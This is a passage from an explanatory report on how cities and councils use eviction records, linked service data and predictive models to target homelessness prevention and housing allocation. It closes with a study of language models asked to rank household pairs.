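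Lawyers mostly become involved after the data have helped to find tenants. The Legal Aid Society of Greater Cincinnati is a partner in the city's programme, and New York's outreach workers connect tenants with free lawyers. In both cities, the lawyers then work on the cases in the usual way.

Cities can also use records to scrutinize landlords. New York's analysts grouped homes by owner to find landlords whose buildings housed unusually few people with rent vouchers. Gizmodo reports that the city's human rights body later filed discrimination complaints against five large landlords, who together controlled more than 20,000 homes. The report doesn't show that the data led to the complaints. Mashiat and colleagues suggest that the links they made between owners and company names could support similar scrutiny, but warn that outreach which alienates landlords could leave fewer cheap homes to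 rent.

### What eviction records leave out

Court records miss evictions that never go to court, such as when a landlord changes the locks or a tenant leaves after a threatening letter. The Allegheny County model therefore leaves out these tenants, and in St. Louis their buildings look safer than they are. According to citymeetings.nyc's *HPD's use of data in enforcement programs and building selection for litigation* (2024), New York's housing agency told a council hearing that year that it did not look specifically at illegal evictions when choosing buildings for enforcement, though it did consider court findings of harassment.

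In St. Louis, 4,351 filings, nearly 9% of the total, were unusable because the researchers could not map their addresses. If bad addresses are more common for some kinds of housing, such as rooms in subdivided houses, the model will underestimate the risk there.

An eviction filing usually lists the people on the lease, so a partner or adult child who isn't named will probably never get a score, even though they lose the same home. Matching by name alone can also link a case to the wrong person. The St. Louis court files don't include race or gender. In Allegheny County, the researchers got both from service records, where race is more often blank for people who have had little contact with the county.

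Accurate filings can also be misleading. Some landlords file repeatedly to get tenants to pay late rent, without ever intending to remove them. A tenant can have five filings in a year and keep their home, while a neighbour with one filing has to leave within weeks.

Sealing, which hides a case from public view, protects tenants but removes data. California, for example, keeps most eviction cases closed to the public unless the landlord wins within 60 days of filing. A law could let a public agency see sealed cases for prevention work, but a tenants' union that copies cases from the court's public website would still lose access to them. Many places have little usable data even without sealing. New America's *Strengthening Housing Stability with Data* (2026) describes a 12-month network that helped nine local and state partners collect and analyse eviction records.

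### The same records in landlords' hands

Companies that screen rental applicants also use these court records. Their reports can include cases that the tenant won or the landlord dropped, and the next landlord may see only that a case was filed.

Suppose a woman withholds rent because of mould, her landlord files a case, and they settle. In Allegheny County, the filing would make her a candidate for rent help. But when she looks for her next flat, a landlord could reject her because the same filing appears in a screening report, which makes homelessness more likely. Eviction records that are cleaner, better linked and easier to search are more useful both for finding tenants who need help and for screening tenants out.

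Landlords also collect their own data. A campaign guide by Kairos gives the example of a tenant who loses a rent-stabilised flat after the landlord learns from an electronic door system how often a partner stays over. A case like that would then appear in the court records that other landlords search.

Leaking the scores would be riskier than leaking the filings, because Allegheny's model also uses mental health and shelter records. Data-Smart City Solutions reports that the county releases nothing about individuals. A building score doesn't reveal any one person's history, but a lender or insurer could use it against the building, and the owner might respond by refusing poorer applicants. Mashiat and colleagues say they have not yet shared their building scores, partly to avoid unintended consequences.

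### When the rent money runs out

Pandemic aid paid for far more rent help than these programmes can now offer. From March 2021, Allegheny County gave more than $129 million to over 20,000 households, 15,658 of them in 2022, according to the county DHS's *Allegheny County 2022 Highlights Report*. The researchers assumed a capacity of 100 people a month, or about 1,200 a year. The county began fine-tuning its rent programme in 2023 because it knew the money was ending.

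Chicago set up emergency rent aid in 2021 with an $8 million federal grant, and the aid could cover up to 15 months of missed rent. City Bureau's *Fewer Resources to Prevent Evictions Leaving Chicago Renters Exposed* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the funding had expired and the city had no plan to replace it. In Cincinnati, a study reported by WVXU (2025) found that the city's rent assistance budget was too small for the existing need. The predictive programme there still has funding, but only enough to serve families inside the city limits.

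Allegheny's weekly lists depend on the same shrinking budget. Baumann writes that funding is uncertain and that the county will reconsider the balance between tenants who apply and tenants it seeks out. Cutting outreach would mostly affect people who have been homeless before, while cutting the waiting list would mostly affect people who have not.

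## England and Canada: local pilots

Unlike Cincinnati's programme, the one in Maidstone, a district in south-east England, had a comparison group. This was unplanned: the council had too few staff to act on every alert from its new system. Using that comparison, the council has reported very large results. In Canada, the city of London, Ontario, built its own model to predict which shelter users would still be in shelters months later.

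### How Maidstone's alerts work

English councils must try to prevent homelessness once a household is within 56 days of losing its home. Maidstone Borough Council wanted to start earlier. Applications for help had risen 58% in five years, according to *Homelessness prevention by Maidstone Borough Council and xantura*, by the homelessness charity Crisis. The council worked with the consultancy EY and the data company Xantura on a system called OneView.

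OneView combines records from 15 council services and outside agencies, including the social housing waiting list, council tax, housing benefit, rent debts to a housing association, and the county council's data on families with many problems. When a household crosses a risk threshold that the council and Xantura agreed on, the housing team gets an alert, usually three to six months before the expected crisis. An officer with a background in debt advice reads a summary of the household's records, then contacts them to offer help with budgeting, benefits, rent or family mediation.

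These records show debt better than family conflict. According to the UK government's national homelessness plan of December 2025, the most common reason for homelessness in England is that friends or relatives will no longer put someone up. A young man whose parents are about to throw him out may have no rent account or council tax bill. Maidstone Borough Council's slides, *Using data to identify households at risk of homelessness*, list people evicted by their parents among the groups the council wanted to add.

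### The legal basis for sharing records

The council needed a lawful reason to combine information that people had given to different bodies for different purposes. In Government Business' *Tackling homelessness with data*, the council's head of housing, John Littlemore, says the system complies with "legal gateways" (powers to share data for a set purpose), supported by data-sharing agreements, but he doesn't name the powers.

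The legal basis is clearer for a later trial of Xantura's system in other English councils. MHCLG's *Homelessness and rough sleeping* (2024), a privacy notice from the housing ministry, relies on three provisions:

- **Ordinary personal data:** Article 6(1)(e) of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows public bodies to use data when they need it for a task in the public interest.
- **Sensitive data, such as health and ethnicity:** Article 9(2)(g) allows its use for reasons of substantial public interest.
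- **Criminal convictions:** the ministry also relies on paragraph 6 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018.

None of these provisions requires consent, so the councils can search the records of residents who have never asked for housing help. Residents can object, ask for corrections and complain to the data regulator, but only if they know about the search.

The council also replaces names with codes before the data reach Xantura, and restores them only when an authorised officer opens a case. This protects people against a leak at the company, but the officer still sees debts and family problems that a resident may never have told the housing team about.

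### The announced results

| Account | Period | Alerts | Households contacted | Became homeless, contacted | Became homeless, not contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | First year | 650 | 260 | 0.4% | 40% |
| Government Business | 2020 | About 650 | 250 | 2% | 40% |
| Maidstone Borough Council | January 2021 to November 2022 | 568 | 194 | 1.5% of the 135 who engaged | 76% |

The first two rows seem to describe the same year, and the difference between 0.4% and 2% is only about four households. The jump from 40% to 76% matters more. Crisis reports that another 30% of the uncontacted households asked for help because they were threatened with homelessness. If the 76% includes such households, it is close to the earlier total of 70% (40% plus 30%), and many of the households counted as homeless still had a home when they asked for help.

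The publicity went further than these figures. EY's *How data can stop homelessness before it starts* says data analytics "reduced homelessness by 40%". Maidstone Borough Council's *MBC housing team wins national award for preventing homelessness* reports that the project kept more than 100 households from becoming homeless and cut the risk by 40%. Both claims are probably based on the rate of homelessness in the uncontacted group, since 40% of the 260 contacted households is 104. This assumes that the contacted households would have become homeless at the same rate without a call. The 40% figure doesn't mean that homelessness in Maidstone fell by that much.

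### Was the comparison fair?

The council left 59 households out of its later result because they didn't engage with the officer. Households that ignore calls may be worse off, so leaving them out could make the programme look more effective than it was. But even if all 59 had become homeless, the rate for everyone contacted would have been 31% (61 of 194), still far below 76%.

The bigger problem is that the council and Crisis don't explain how the officer picked the 194 or the 260, only that there wasn't time to call everyone. If the officer took alerts in the order they arrived, the two groups could be quite similar. If the officer favoured households with a working phone number or a debt that a grant could clear, those households would probably have done better anyway. The pilot results in Los Angeles have a similar weakness, but researchers there at least adjusted for recorded differences.

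The council's slides show a "due diligence" check between the alert and the call, which could have created a large gap between contacted and uncontacted households even if the calls helped no one. Suppose an officer checks ten alerts and finds that four of the households have already applied as homeless. A prevention call to those four would be pointless, so they may be recorded as alerts not acted on. They would then count as homeless households that the council failed to contact, although the alert came too late to help them.

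The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. The council's figures imply that a call and some advice cut the risk by about 98%, more than the nearly 80% cut from financial help in the Santa Clara County trial.

Maidstone could contact only about a third of the flagged households, so it could have avoided the problem by choosing that third at random, as the Los Angeles trial does.

### The savings

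The council's slides put savings from January 2021 to November 2022 at £344,000. Of this, £238,000 is for preventing homelessness cases, £32,000 for lower debts and £74,000 for extra benefits that residents claimed. The extra benefits help residents but are a cost to the taxpayer, not a saving.

The £238,000 also seems too high on the council's own figures. The council counted all 133 engaged households that stayed housed as prevented cases, but 24% of the households it didn't contact also stayed housed. At that rate, about 32 of the 135 engaged households would have kept their homes without a call, leaving about 101 prevented cases. At the same saving per household, the total would be about £181,000.

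The council estimated that contacting the remaining households would have saved another £595,000 by preventing homelessness. At the same saving per household, that would have required preventing about 330 cases, but only 282 of those households became homeless.

### Use since then, and a proper trial

Maidstone used the early results to argue successfully for a second officer. In a news item published after the national plan, Maidstone Borough Council describes the system in the present tense and reports that the plan features it as a case study. The council claims savings and fewer homeless households between June 2023 and January 2025, but gives no figures. However, Arundel (2025) writes in *Can we predict and prevent homelessness?* that Maidstone had "previously" used predictive analytics. The council probably still had the system in 2026, but the published evidence of its results only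 runs to January 2025.

According to Maidstone's slides, seven more Kent districts were using the system or preparing to. Open Council Network's *To award a contract to Xantura Limited for the implementation and licensing* (2025) records that Breckland, in Norfolk, bought a homelessness-prevention system from Xantura in May 2025. The spread may be limited, because many councils can't even forecast overall local demand for temporary housing, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank.

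Four councils have joined a randomised trial run by the Centre for Homelessness Impact: Barking and Dagenham, Newham, Stockport and Test Valley. The 2024 privacy notice also named Kensington and Chelsea, but later lists of participating councils omit it. The Centre's *How a predictive model can help end homelessness* (2025) describes the design. Xantura's model lists about 500 people in each area who may become homeless within nine months. The research firm Verian randomly splits each list in half. Council staff call people in one half to offer support, while people in the other half can still ask for the usual help.

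The model leaves out protected characteristics such as ethnicity and sex, but it could still treat groups unequally because debts and benefit claims can differ between groups and act as proxies for these characteristics. The evaluators collect data on ethnicity, gender and disability, so they can check whether the support works better for some groups than for others.

With about 1,000 people in each half, the trial could detect an effect much smaller than Maidstone's gap of 38 percentage points. If 40% of the uncalled group became homeless, as in Maidstone's first year, a gap of a little over 4 points would be statistically significant. But the trial was due to last three months, and if researchers follow people for only that long, they will miss much of the homelessness that the model predicts over nine months.

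The Centre for Homelessness Impact's *Using data to prevent homelessness* gave autumn 2025 as the date for results, and Arundel later gave 2026. No results seem to be public yet. So far, the English evidence shows that alerts can identify many households that later ask for help, but not how much effect the calls have.

### Predicting long shelter stays in London, Ontario

*Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches to Prediction of Chronic Homelessness* (VanBerlo, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes the model in London, Ontario, which covers people who are already using shelters. It estimates the chance that a client will be chronically homeless in six months. The city defines chronic homelessness as at least 180 days with a shelter stay in the past year and, unlike the United States, doesn't require a disability. *‘Explainable AI’ predicts homelessness in Ontario city* (Wray, 2020) reports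 that 312 people in the city met this definition in July 2020.

The data came from HIFIS, the Canadian government's database for homelessness services, which more than a dozen local shelters and services share. It held about four years of records on 6,521 people. The researchers took a snapshot of each person's record every 30 days, which gave them 109,575 examples. In 6.56% of these, the person was chronically homeless six months later.

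The model is a neural network with two parts. The first processes how often a person used each service in each of the past six 30-day periods, including shelter stays, case management and refusals at the shelter door. The second combines the result with facts such as age, income, health problems and citizenship. The researchers considered a missed case worse than a false alarm, so they penalised missed cases more heavily in training.

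Average recall was 92.1% and average precision 65.1%. Among 1,000 typical snapshots, about 66 would be followed by chronic homelessness. The model would flag about 93 snapshots, 60 of them correctly, and miss about six of the 66.

These results are far better than those of the American models, but the task is easier. The outcome covers a year ending six months after the prediction, so half of that year has already happened. Someone who has slept in a shelter on each of the past 180 nights will meet the definition even if they move out tomorrow, and someone with 120 nights needs only 60 more. The researchers also counted people who were already chronically homeless and stayed so, so the 92.1% doesn't measure how well the model finds new cases.

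As in Allegheny County, people who avoid services can look safer than they are, because the researchers enter zero for every service in any month when a client has no records. The model could also learn to treat people as low risk if shelters keep turning them away, because they can't build up 180 stays.

### Could a simple rule do the same job?

Because past nights count towards the outcome, a shelter clerk with a spreadsheet could partly predict it by flagging anyone who has spent at least 90 of the past 180 nights in a shelter. People who continue at that rate will reach about 180 nights in a year.

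As an invented example, suppose that 50 of the 66 future cases already have 90 nights or more. The rule finds those 50, and the model finds the same 50 plus ten others. The city would be paying to build, check and retrain a neural network to find those ten people. They probably have short shelter histories, so the rule would flag them only after more nights in a shelter. The model could be worth the money if staff can offer them housing early, but it probably isn't if the waiting list is longer than the time gained.

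Accuracy figures can also exaggerate the difference between two methods. A man flagged as high-risk counts as a false alarm if he ends the year with 179 nights in shelters and as a success if he ends it with 180, though he needs a home in either case. Messier, John and Malik (2021), in *Predicting Chronic Homelessness*, a study supported by the Calgary Drop-In Centre, argue for comparing algorithms by the histories of the clients they select. An agency could do this with its own records by running the rule and the model on the same past month, then counting the nights that people picked by only one of them went on to spend in shelters.

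Arundel suggests simple if-then rules for English councils that hold less data. Barking and Dagenham has already tried something similar, calling residents who were behind on council tax. Those it called were more likely to agree a payment plan than similar residents it didn't call, though this wasn't a randomised trial either.

### Explanations and consent

A neural network gives a prediction without an explanation, so VanBerlo and colleagues added a second method that estimates which facts about a client raised or lowered the prediction. They wanted staff to be able to trust the result and spot bias. A caseworker could notice from the explanation that a prediction depends on an out-of-date income. But the explanation covers what affected the prediction, not what caused the person's homelessness, so if a health problem raises a client's score, treating the problem won't necessarily get the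 client out of the shelter.

London also asked for consent. Global News reports that the developers chose to follow the European GDPR, and that people must agree to take part and can leave at any time. The English councils work under the British version of the same law but rely on its public-interest provision instead of consent. Asking for consent is easier in London because its clients are already talking to shelter staff, whereas an English council would have to contact every household before it knew which were at risk. But the model can't flag anyone who refuses, and people who distrust public services may be the most likely to refuse.

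The city launched the tool in August 2020, after a test that followed a group of people for six months (World Economic Forum, 2020). By the time of the Global News report, 20 organisations were supplying data and caseworkers were receiving the predictions. The researchers had planned to publish their code so that other cities with the same federal database could train their own versions. CTV News' *Ottawa latest city to turn to AI to predict chronic homelessness* describes a similar project that Ottawa later began with a researcher at Carleton University, using data such as age, gender, Indigenous identity and citizenship. Neither city seems to have published evidence that the predictions got anyone housed sooner, and it is unclear whether London's caseworkers still use the tool in 2026.

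## What workers, unhoused people and officials say about the scores

Tools like the one in London, Ontario, depend on caseworkers to act on predictions and on clients to provide the information behind them. Researchers have asked both groups, and some officials, about risk scores in Allegheny County and Los Angeles. In Toronto, researchers watched staff create the kind of records that scores use. These studies are small, and researchers mostly recruited participants through the agencies involved, so the results can't show how common each view is.

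### Eight comic strips about one score

*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 21 people about a housing score that had been in use for over two years. The paper uses a pseudonym for the score, but the county reports it cites are about the AHA. Four of those interviewed were county outreach workers who ran the assessment every day, five worked for non-profits, and 12 were or had been homeless.

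Few people outside the county's analytics team knew how the software worked, so the researchers drew eight comic strips, one for each stage of building and running it. Each strip introduced a choice the developers had faced, such as which events would show that homelessness was harming someone. The participant then filled a blank panel with their own answer and saw some anonymous answers from others. The last panel showed what the county had done.

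The sessions averaged 108 minutes and were one-to-one, so unhoused people could criticise the county without its staff in the room. But people were also shown each other's criticisms, which may have spread them. The number who shared an objection would therefore be a poor measure of how many had reached it independently.

### Whose harm the score measures

Some participants rejected the idea of ranking people at all, because they saw housing as a right. Others accepted the need for a queue when homes are scarce but objected to the three events the AHA predicted: jail bookings, mental health stays and frequent emergency-room visits. One formerly homeless person thought the tool favoured people who cause problems for others over those "suffering internally". A service provider pointed out that these events are expensive and suspected that the score measured costs to powerful institutions more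 than harm to people.

The developers don't seem to have set out to save money, since they first considered predicting deaths. But the objection holds whatever their motive, because someone who suffers out of sight costs the county little and is likely to get a low score.

County workers gave an example of how service use can misrepresent need. A person goes to the emergency room every week for two years and then stops, and outreach workers find that they have moved into a tent. Their health is probably worse, but their recent records look better. Other people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. One county worker said, "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". The county could check whether people whose service use suddenly drops are more likely to die than others with the same score.

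A service provider also thought the score put the wrong people first. The provider said that a 25-year-old woman new to the street would score close to the bottom, although she is in more danger than someone who has lived there for years. The 2025 update probably made this worse, because predicted homelessness now accounts for half the possible points and a newcomer has little history to predict it from.

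### Records that are wrong, old or hostile

Some people avoided services because of what staff had written about them. One formerly homeless man went to hospital in severe pain but left after staff searched him three times. He attributed the searches to his record there. A woman said doctors missed her cancer because they thought she was seeking opioids. Records of such visits can understate how ill a person is, and people treated this way are less likely to return.

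Other participants described people the records miss or misrepresent. Free clinics and medical outreach teams don't track patients' records. Victims of domestic violence may give false details so their abuser can't find them. People can also be too unwell to recognise how vulnerable they are.

Even accurate records go out of date. One woman had been homeless before because she grew up in foster care and had no family to help her. Now she was at risk again because she was too ill to work. She tried to phone the county to update her information but couldn't reach anyone.

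Participants disagreed about whether the score should consider race, which the developers had left out of the first version. One service provider asked how a tool could be fair to Black people if it ignored the discrimination they face every day. An unhoused African American participant thought race shouldn't count, because anything can happen to anyone.

### Staff who can't explain a low score

County workers had to give clients scores that the workers thought were wrong. One worker described a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored 3 out of 10. The worker could ask the county to give him priority, but each request took a lot of effort. Workers could also use the Alt-AHA interview when they disagreed with a score, but they said their managers discouraged it.

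One worker said the developers had told a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". The county had published long technical reports on the model, which Kuo and colleagues used as the basis for their comic strips, but the information hadn't reached the people who gave clients their scores. After the session, the same worker felt able to be more open with clients.

Service providers used to discuss at least once a year which questions the old questionnaire should include, and they also missed those discussions. They remembered a few meetings before the AHA's launch but no follow-up. The 12 current and former clients gave useful criticism of specific choices of data and outcomes, though one county worker doubted that clients could say anything useful about the algorithm, as opposed to the housing programmes.

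The evidence that consultation used to be better comes mainly from the service providers. At least three of the four county workers had worked on the outreach team for only about two years, so they probably had little experience of the old system.

### The county's own focus groups

The county had consulted clients before the launch. The Department of Human Services' *Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020) describes five groups with 29 shelter residents, held in January and February 2020. Two groups were for young people, two for single adults and people with long spells of homelessness, and one for families.

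Overall, the residents preferred the planned process. They found the VI-SPDAT interview long and repetitive, and said it upset people who had been through trauma. Questions about sex, hospital stays, risky behaviour and family were especially upsetting. Several residents had seen older people become frustrated on the phone when staff asked them to repeat themselves, and one caller hung up.

Their support was conditional. They wanted to check that the county's information was correct and up to date, and they worried that the score would be based on stereotypes. They also saw some good in the old interview because it asked everyone the same questions.

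In reply, the county pointed to an online portal where clients can see their records and report mistakes. It promised to keep checking the model for bias and said workers would still use their own judgement.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in the objections they report. In both, participants worried about wrong or missing records, said that some people go to hospital for shelter, and wanted facts missing from the database to be considered.

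The findings differ partly because people compared the score with different things. Most of the shelter residents had been through the old interview, so a shorter one was an obvious improvement. Kuo and colleagues asked people to judge each part of the AHA, so the natural comparison was with their own idea of who needs a home most. By then, staff had also seen two years of real scores, which nobody had in early 2020. The early 2020 focus groups also did not include caseworkers or service providers, who later made some of the strongest criticisms.

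Who asked the questions probably affected the answers too. County employees ran the focus groups, and the residents might soon need housing from the same county. The county promised in the consent form that refusing to take part would not affect their services. But the script had facilitators say that experts had been "very supportive so far" and that the county expected the new process to be less stressful. The script also described the score as a measure of who was most at risk of harm, without listing the events the model would predict. Kuo and colleagues, who were independent of the county, listed those events.

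Neither study collected opinions neutrally, because the county's script encouraged approval and the comic strips encouraged criticism. The county also didn't report how many of the 29 residents preferred the new process. The safest conclusion is that clients disliked the old interview, which doesn't mean they would accept any score that replaced it.

### How staff make the records

Some doubts about records concern how staff create them, which interviews alone can't show. Moon and colleagues spent three months with Toronto's homelessness services, interviewing 31 staff and watching 21 of them work for about 60 hours.

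Toronto avoids risk scores. The city designed its own assessment with Indigenous organisations, frontline staff and people who had used the services, because they thought tools like the VI-SPDAT could be biased. Staff ask what support a client needs and update the answers as they get to know the person. Most of the workers supported this approach.

Record-keeping still strains workers' relations with clients. People who phone for a shelter bed often find that none is free, and have to answer some of the same questions when they call again the next day. Shelter staff then repeat many of these questions because they can't see other services' notes. The city restricts access to protect clients' privacy. One supervisor said the restriction gives people a fresh start, since staff might otherwise read someone's file and turn them away.

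Asking clients the same questions repeatedly also produces bad data. One frustrated client, who was white, told a worker that he was Black. Staff are trained to record what clients say about themselves, so the database can list the same person under several races or genders. These answers can matter because some groups can get priority for housing.

In another case, a client arrived from hospital, weak and struggling on the stairs, but said they had no medical problems. Staff wrote down that answer so the client could go to bed, and left the housing worker to ask again later. This was considerate, but a model trained on the database would treat the client as healthy until someone corrected the entry.

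The quality of a record also depends on the shelter where staff collect it. Only two of the six shelters the researchers visited had fairly private rooms for intake interviews. Others used a dining hall or an open area near the door, where people are less willing to talk about their health. At two shelters, staff wrote the answers on paper and typed them up later, between requests for laundry and medication. Missing answers may therefore be due more to conditions at the shelter than to the client's circumstances.

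Moon and colleagues recommend Toronto's approach as an alternative to risk scores. However, it works best where there are enough staff to build trust, so the files of clients at busy shelters may contain less information. Someone also still has to decide who gets the next home. Toronto relies partly on categories such as chronic homelessness and Indigenous identity, which are easier to explain than a score but can't be used to choose between two people in the same category.

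### A matching policy for Los Angeles

*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* reports interviews with 13 policymakers who influence how Los Angeles allocates housing. Most sat on advisory bodies, and the rest represented leading service providers. Four had worked as caseworkers or as matchers, who pair clients with homes, and two had been homeless. Los Angeles had no AI matching tool, so the researchers showed the policymakers results from a hypothetical one.

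Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, had designed this policy using the city's records. It works in three steps:

1. A model estimates each person's chance of staying out of homelessness for two years with no housing, with rapid rehousing, and with each of two types of supportive housing.
2. The policy gives each kind of housing a price, in percentage points, that reflects how much good the place could do for someone else. Scarcer housing tends to have a higher price.
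3. Each person joins the queue where their estimated chance minus the price is highest. Each queue is first come, first served.

In an invented example with one type of supportive housing, rapid rehousing has a price of 8 points and supportive housing has a price of 25.

| Person | No housing | Rapid rehousing | Supportive housing | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 62 − 8 = 54 | 85 − 25 = **60** | Supportive housing |
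| B | 60 | 75 − 8 = **67** | 80 − 25 = 55 | Rapid rehousing |
| C | **80** | 84 − 8 = 76 | 90 − 25 = 65 | No housing |

All three would do best in supportive housing, but only A gains enough to justify the points deducted for it. To meet a fairness target, the policy changes the deductions for a group. If B belonged to a group that was getting too little supportive housing, lowering that group's deduction for it to 10 points would raise B's result to 70 and move B into the supportive housing queue. Someone outside the group with the same estimates would stay in the queue for rapid rehousing. When the groups are racial, federal civil rights law may prohibit using different deductions.

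Tang and colleagues trained the policy on people assessed from 2015 to 2017 and tested it on those assessed in 2018 and 2019. They estimated that 62.5% of people would stay out of homelessness under the policy, compared with 59.5% under the real placements and 54.3% if nobody got housing. The same homes would therefore raise the share by about 8 percentage points over no housing instead of 5, and about 500 more people a year would leave homelessness. Adding fairness targets barely reduced the gain. The most vulnerable people also tended to benefit most, so in these data prioritizing vulnerability did not conflict with prioritizing benefit.

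These figures are model estimates based on a loose definition of success. A person counts as a success if the city has no record of them in a shelter or with an outreach team for two years, so someone who sleeps in a car or moves away can count. This helps explain why more than half of people are estimated to succeed without housing.

In simulations, the average wait fell from 213 days to 18 for rapid rehousing, and from 266 days or more to about 30 for supportive housing. Much of this drop probably comes from shorter lists, because there was housing for only about 23 of every 100 people assessed and the policy would send the rest straight to the "no housing" queue.

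### What the policymakers thought

The policymakers saw an earlier estimate, in which the policy helped about 300 more people leave homelessness. Before the interview, ten of the 13 had mixed feelings about using AI to match people to housing, two were positive and one was negative. Afterwards, five were positive, seven were mixed and one was still negative. Nobody became less favourable. (The text of the study says that four people became more positive, but its table of answers shows five.)

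This is weak evidence of support. Two of the researchers, Eric Rice and Phebe Vayanos, had helped design the policy, and people may be polite about a tool when its designers ask about it. The interviewer also didn't always correct misunderstandings about AI.

The policymakers' detailed comments are more useful, because they show where the policy doesn't fit the housing system.

The researchers showed policymakers two ways to make the policy fair across racial groups. One gave each group the same rate of supportive housing, and the other gave each group the same rate of leaving homelessness. The policymakers disagreed about which was better. One preferred equal housing rates because past decisions might have distorted the outcome data. Another pointed out that not everyone needs supportive housing. The choice matters in Los Angeles, where Black clients already get supportive housing at least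 as often as other groups but return to homelessness much more often. Neither version would help people who are never assessed, and one policymaker said that outreach teams serve too few Hispanic people.

The policy treats all supportive housing of one type as the same, but some buildings are old or in poor areas, and many accept only certain groups, such as older people or those with a mental illness. Some clients lack documents or don't want the home they are offered. The database may record that two people have a disability without showing that one has an artificial leg and the other has schizophrenia. Four policymakers imagined an additional AI tool that would help caseworkers find the homes a client qualifies for, and one suggested it could also warn them about missing forms.

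**Transparency.** With a queue, staff could tell clients their place in line and roughly how long they would wait. The policymakers were divided on whether staff should do this. Those with doubts worried that clients would lose trust if the estimate was wrong, and that someone facing a ten-year wait might give up on services altogether. But one of them said they would want this information if they were homeless themselves.

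Many also distrusted the city's data, which they called "horrible" and "messy". One said staff tick a box when a client is housed but rarely find out whether the home was a good match. Another worried that agencies with poor records would lose places for their clients.

### What people say and what they do

Staff may follow a score even if they distrust it. Allegheny's workers criticised the AHA, but Cheng and colleagues found that housing decisions followed it closely. The score sets the order of the waiting list, so workers can't easily ignore it.

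They can work around it, though. The four workers who spoke to Kuo and colleagues said that managers discouraged extra interviews, but staff in Cheng and colleagues' study sometimes used the Alt-AHA for reasons outside the rules. Both accounts could be true, since the four workers were all in the outreach team and office staff may have had more freedom.

In Los Angeles, some policymakers said that clients or caseworkers exaggerate answers on the VI-SPDAT to get a higher score. They were describing other people's behavior, and the studies of inconsistent scores can't show how often this happens. One policymaker said that when a politician called about a client, staff had to house that person whatever their score was. This account is stronger evidence because it describes the policymaker's own work.

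The policymakers' openness to AI doesn't predict how matchers would use it. Tang and colleagues' estimates assume that staff follow every recommendation, but nearly all the policymakers wanted a person to be able to overrule the tool. The gain would fall from about 3 points to 1.5 if matchers ignored half of the recommendations at random and placed those clients as they do now, but it would rise if they overruled only the bad recommendations. It would take a trial to tell which is more likely.

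### Who owns the tool and who answers for errors

In Allegheny County, university researchers built the AHA, county analysts retrained it, outreach workers and intake staff tell clients their scores, and a coordinator decides on referrals. A client who disputes a score usually deals with a worker who can't change it. The online portal lets clients correct a record, but this doesn't help someone whose records are accurate but misleading, such as the man who left the hospital before treatment. A service provider suggested that a trained worker be responsible for the final decision and weigh the score against what the client says.

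Los Angeles policymakers hoped AI would ease the workload of exhausted caseworkers. Turnover is high, and clients often lose their point of contact when a caseworker leaves. But new caseworkers are the least likely to know when an AI recommendation is wrong, and one policymaker warned that stressed staff tend to treat a suggestion as a rule.

Changes in funding rules can also make a tool out of date. Tang and colleagues' policy covers rapid rehousing and supportive housing but doesn't treat transitional housing as a separate option. According to LAist, the Los Angeles region spends about 90% of its main federal homelessness grant on rent, and HUD tried to cap permanent housing at 30% before withdrawing the rule. Under a cap like that, the policy would need new prices and new estimates of who benefits from transitional housing.

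### A change of authority in Los Angeles

The 13 policymakers advise or work with the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which is about to lose control of the system they discussed. LAHSA runs the region's HMIS and coordinated entry, and it supplied the data for the matching policy. In April 2025, the county voted to move more than $300 million a year from LAHSA to a new homelessness department, according to ABC News' *Los Angeles homelessness agency reaches settlement with feds in dispute over spending* (2026).

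Hall (2026), in *LAHSA Settles Federal Suspension Lawsuit with HUD*, reports that LAHSA sued after HUD suspended it from federal funding on 11 June 2026. A judge approved a settlement on 16 November. LAHSA must transfer its main federal grants to the county by 1 April 2027, and the HMIS and coordinated entry by 31 December 2027. After the grants move, it can't take part in HUD-funded work, with a few exceptions. ABC News reports that, according to HUD, LAHSA will also return $150 million. LAHSA denies wrongdoing and admits none in the settlement.

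The dispute was about money, not risk scores, but it changes who would decide whether to adopt them. Researchers who want to test a matching policy will probably need a new data agreement and will have to persuade county officials instead of LAHSA.

In a letter included in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Notice of Filing in Related Case* (2026), the county offered to take over both systems and cited its work on a Housing Acuity Index, which is meant to improve how the region prioritises and matches people. The county didn't explain in the letter how the index works. The department that would take over the systems already runs the Homelessness Prevention Unit, so it would control both the list of people to call before they lose their homes and the queue for housing afterwards.

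The county will inherit LAHSA's records along with the software. HUD says that in 2023 LAHSA couldn't tell whether it had paid for empty hotel rooms, because it hadn't recorded when people left. A matching model trained on records with such gaps couldn't reliably determine how long people stayed or when they became homeless again.

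## Language models asked to rank households

The risk scores in Allegheny County and Los Angeles were built from years of linked local records, which many communities lack. Without such records, a caseworker could still paste two intake forms into a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask which household should go first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) warn that staff may feel pressure to do this. They call it "vibe prioritization", after "vibe coding", in which people let AI write software with little oversight.

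The AHA learned from thousands of past assessments and the events that followed them, so it can estimate a person's chance of an event such as a jail booking. A language model learned from general text, which doesn't include what later happened to each household in St. Louis. In the St. Louis studies below, it usually picked one household from each pair, though in one part of the first study it estimated the risks before choosing. But an agency can use a language model without training anything, and the model can read free text such as case notes.

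### Ten pairs of households

Pokharel and colleagues first gave eight language models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, the ten pairs of St. Louis households that Kube and colleagues had shown to members of the public. The models had to assign one household in each pair to transitional housing and the other to emergency shelter. The prompt explained that transitional housing was scarcer but did not mention a household's risk of needing help again. Each model answered every pair ten times under each of four conditions: with the facts about each household, with the predicted risks, with both, or with the facts and an instruction to make its own predictions before choosing.

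The researchers called a choice "outcome-oriented" if the place went to the household with the lower predicted risk of returning to homelessness, and "vulnerability-oriented" if it went to the one with the higher risk. A model that chose the lower-risk household in seven of ten runs scored 70 for that pair. A high score means the model favours households that are likely to do well, which may not be the ones the place would help most.

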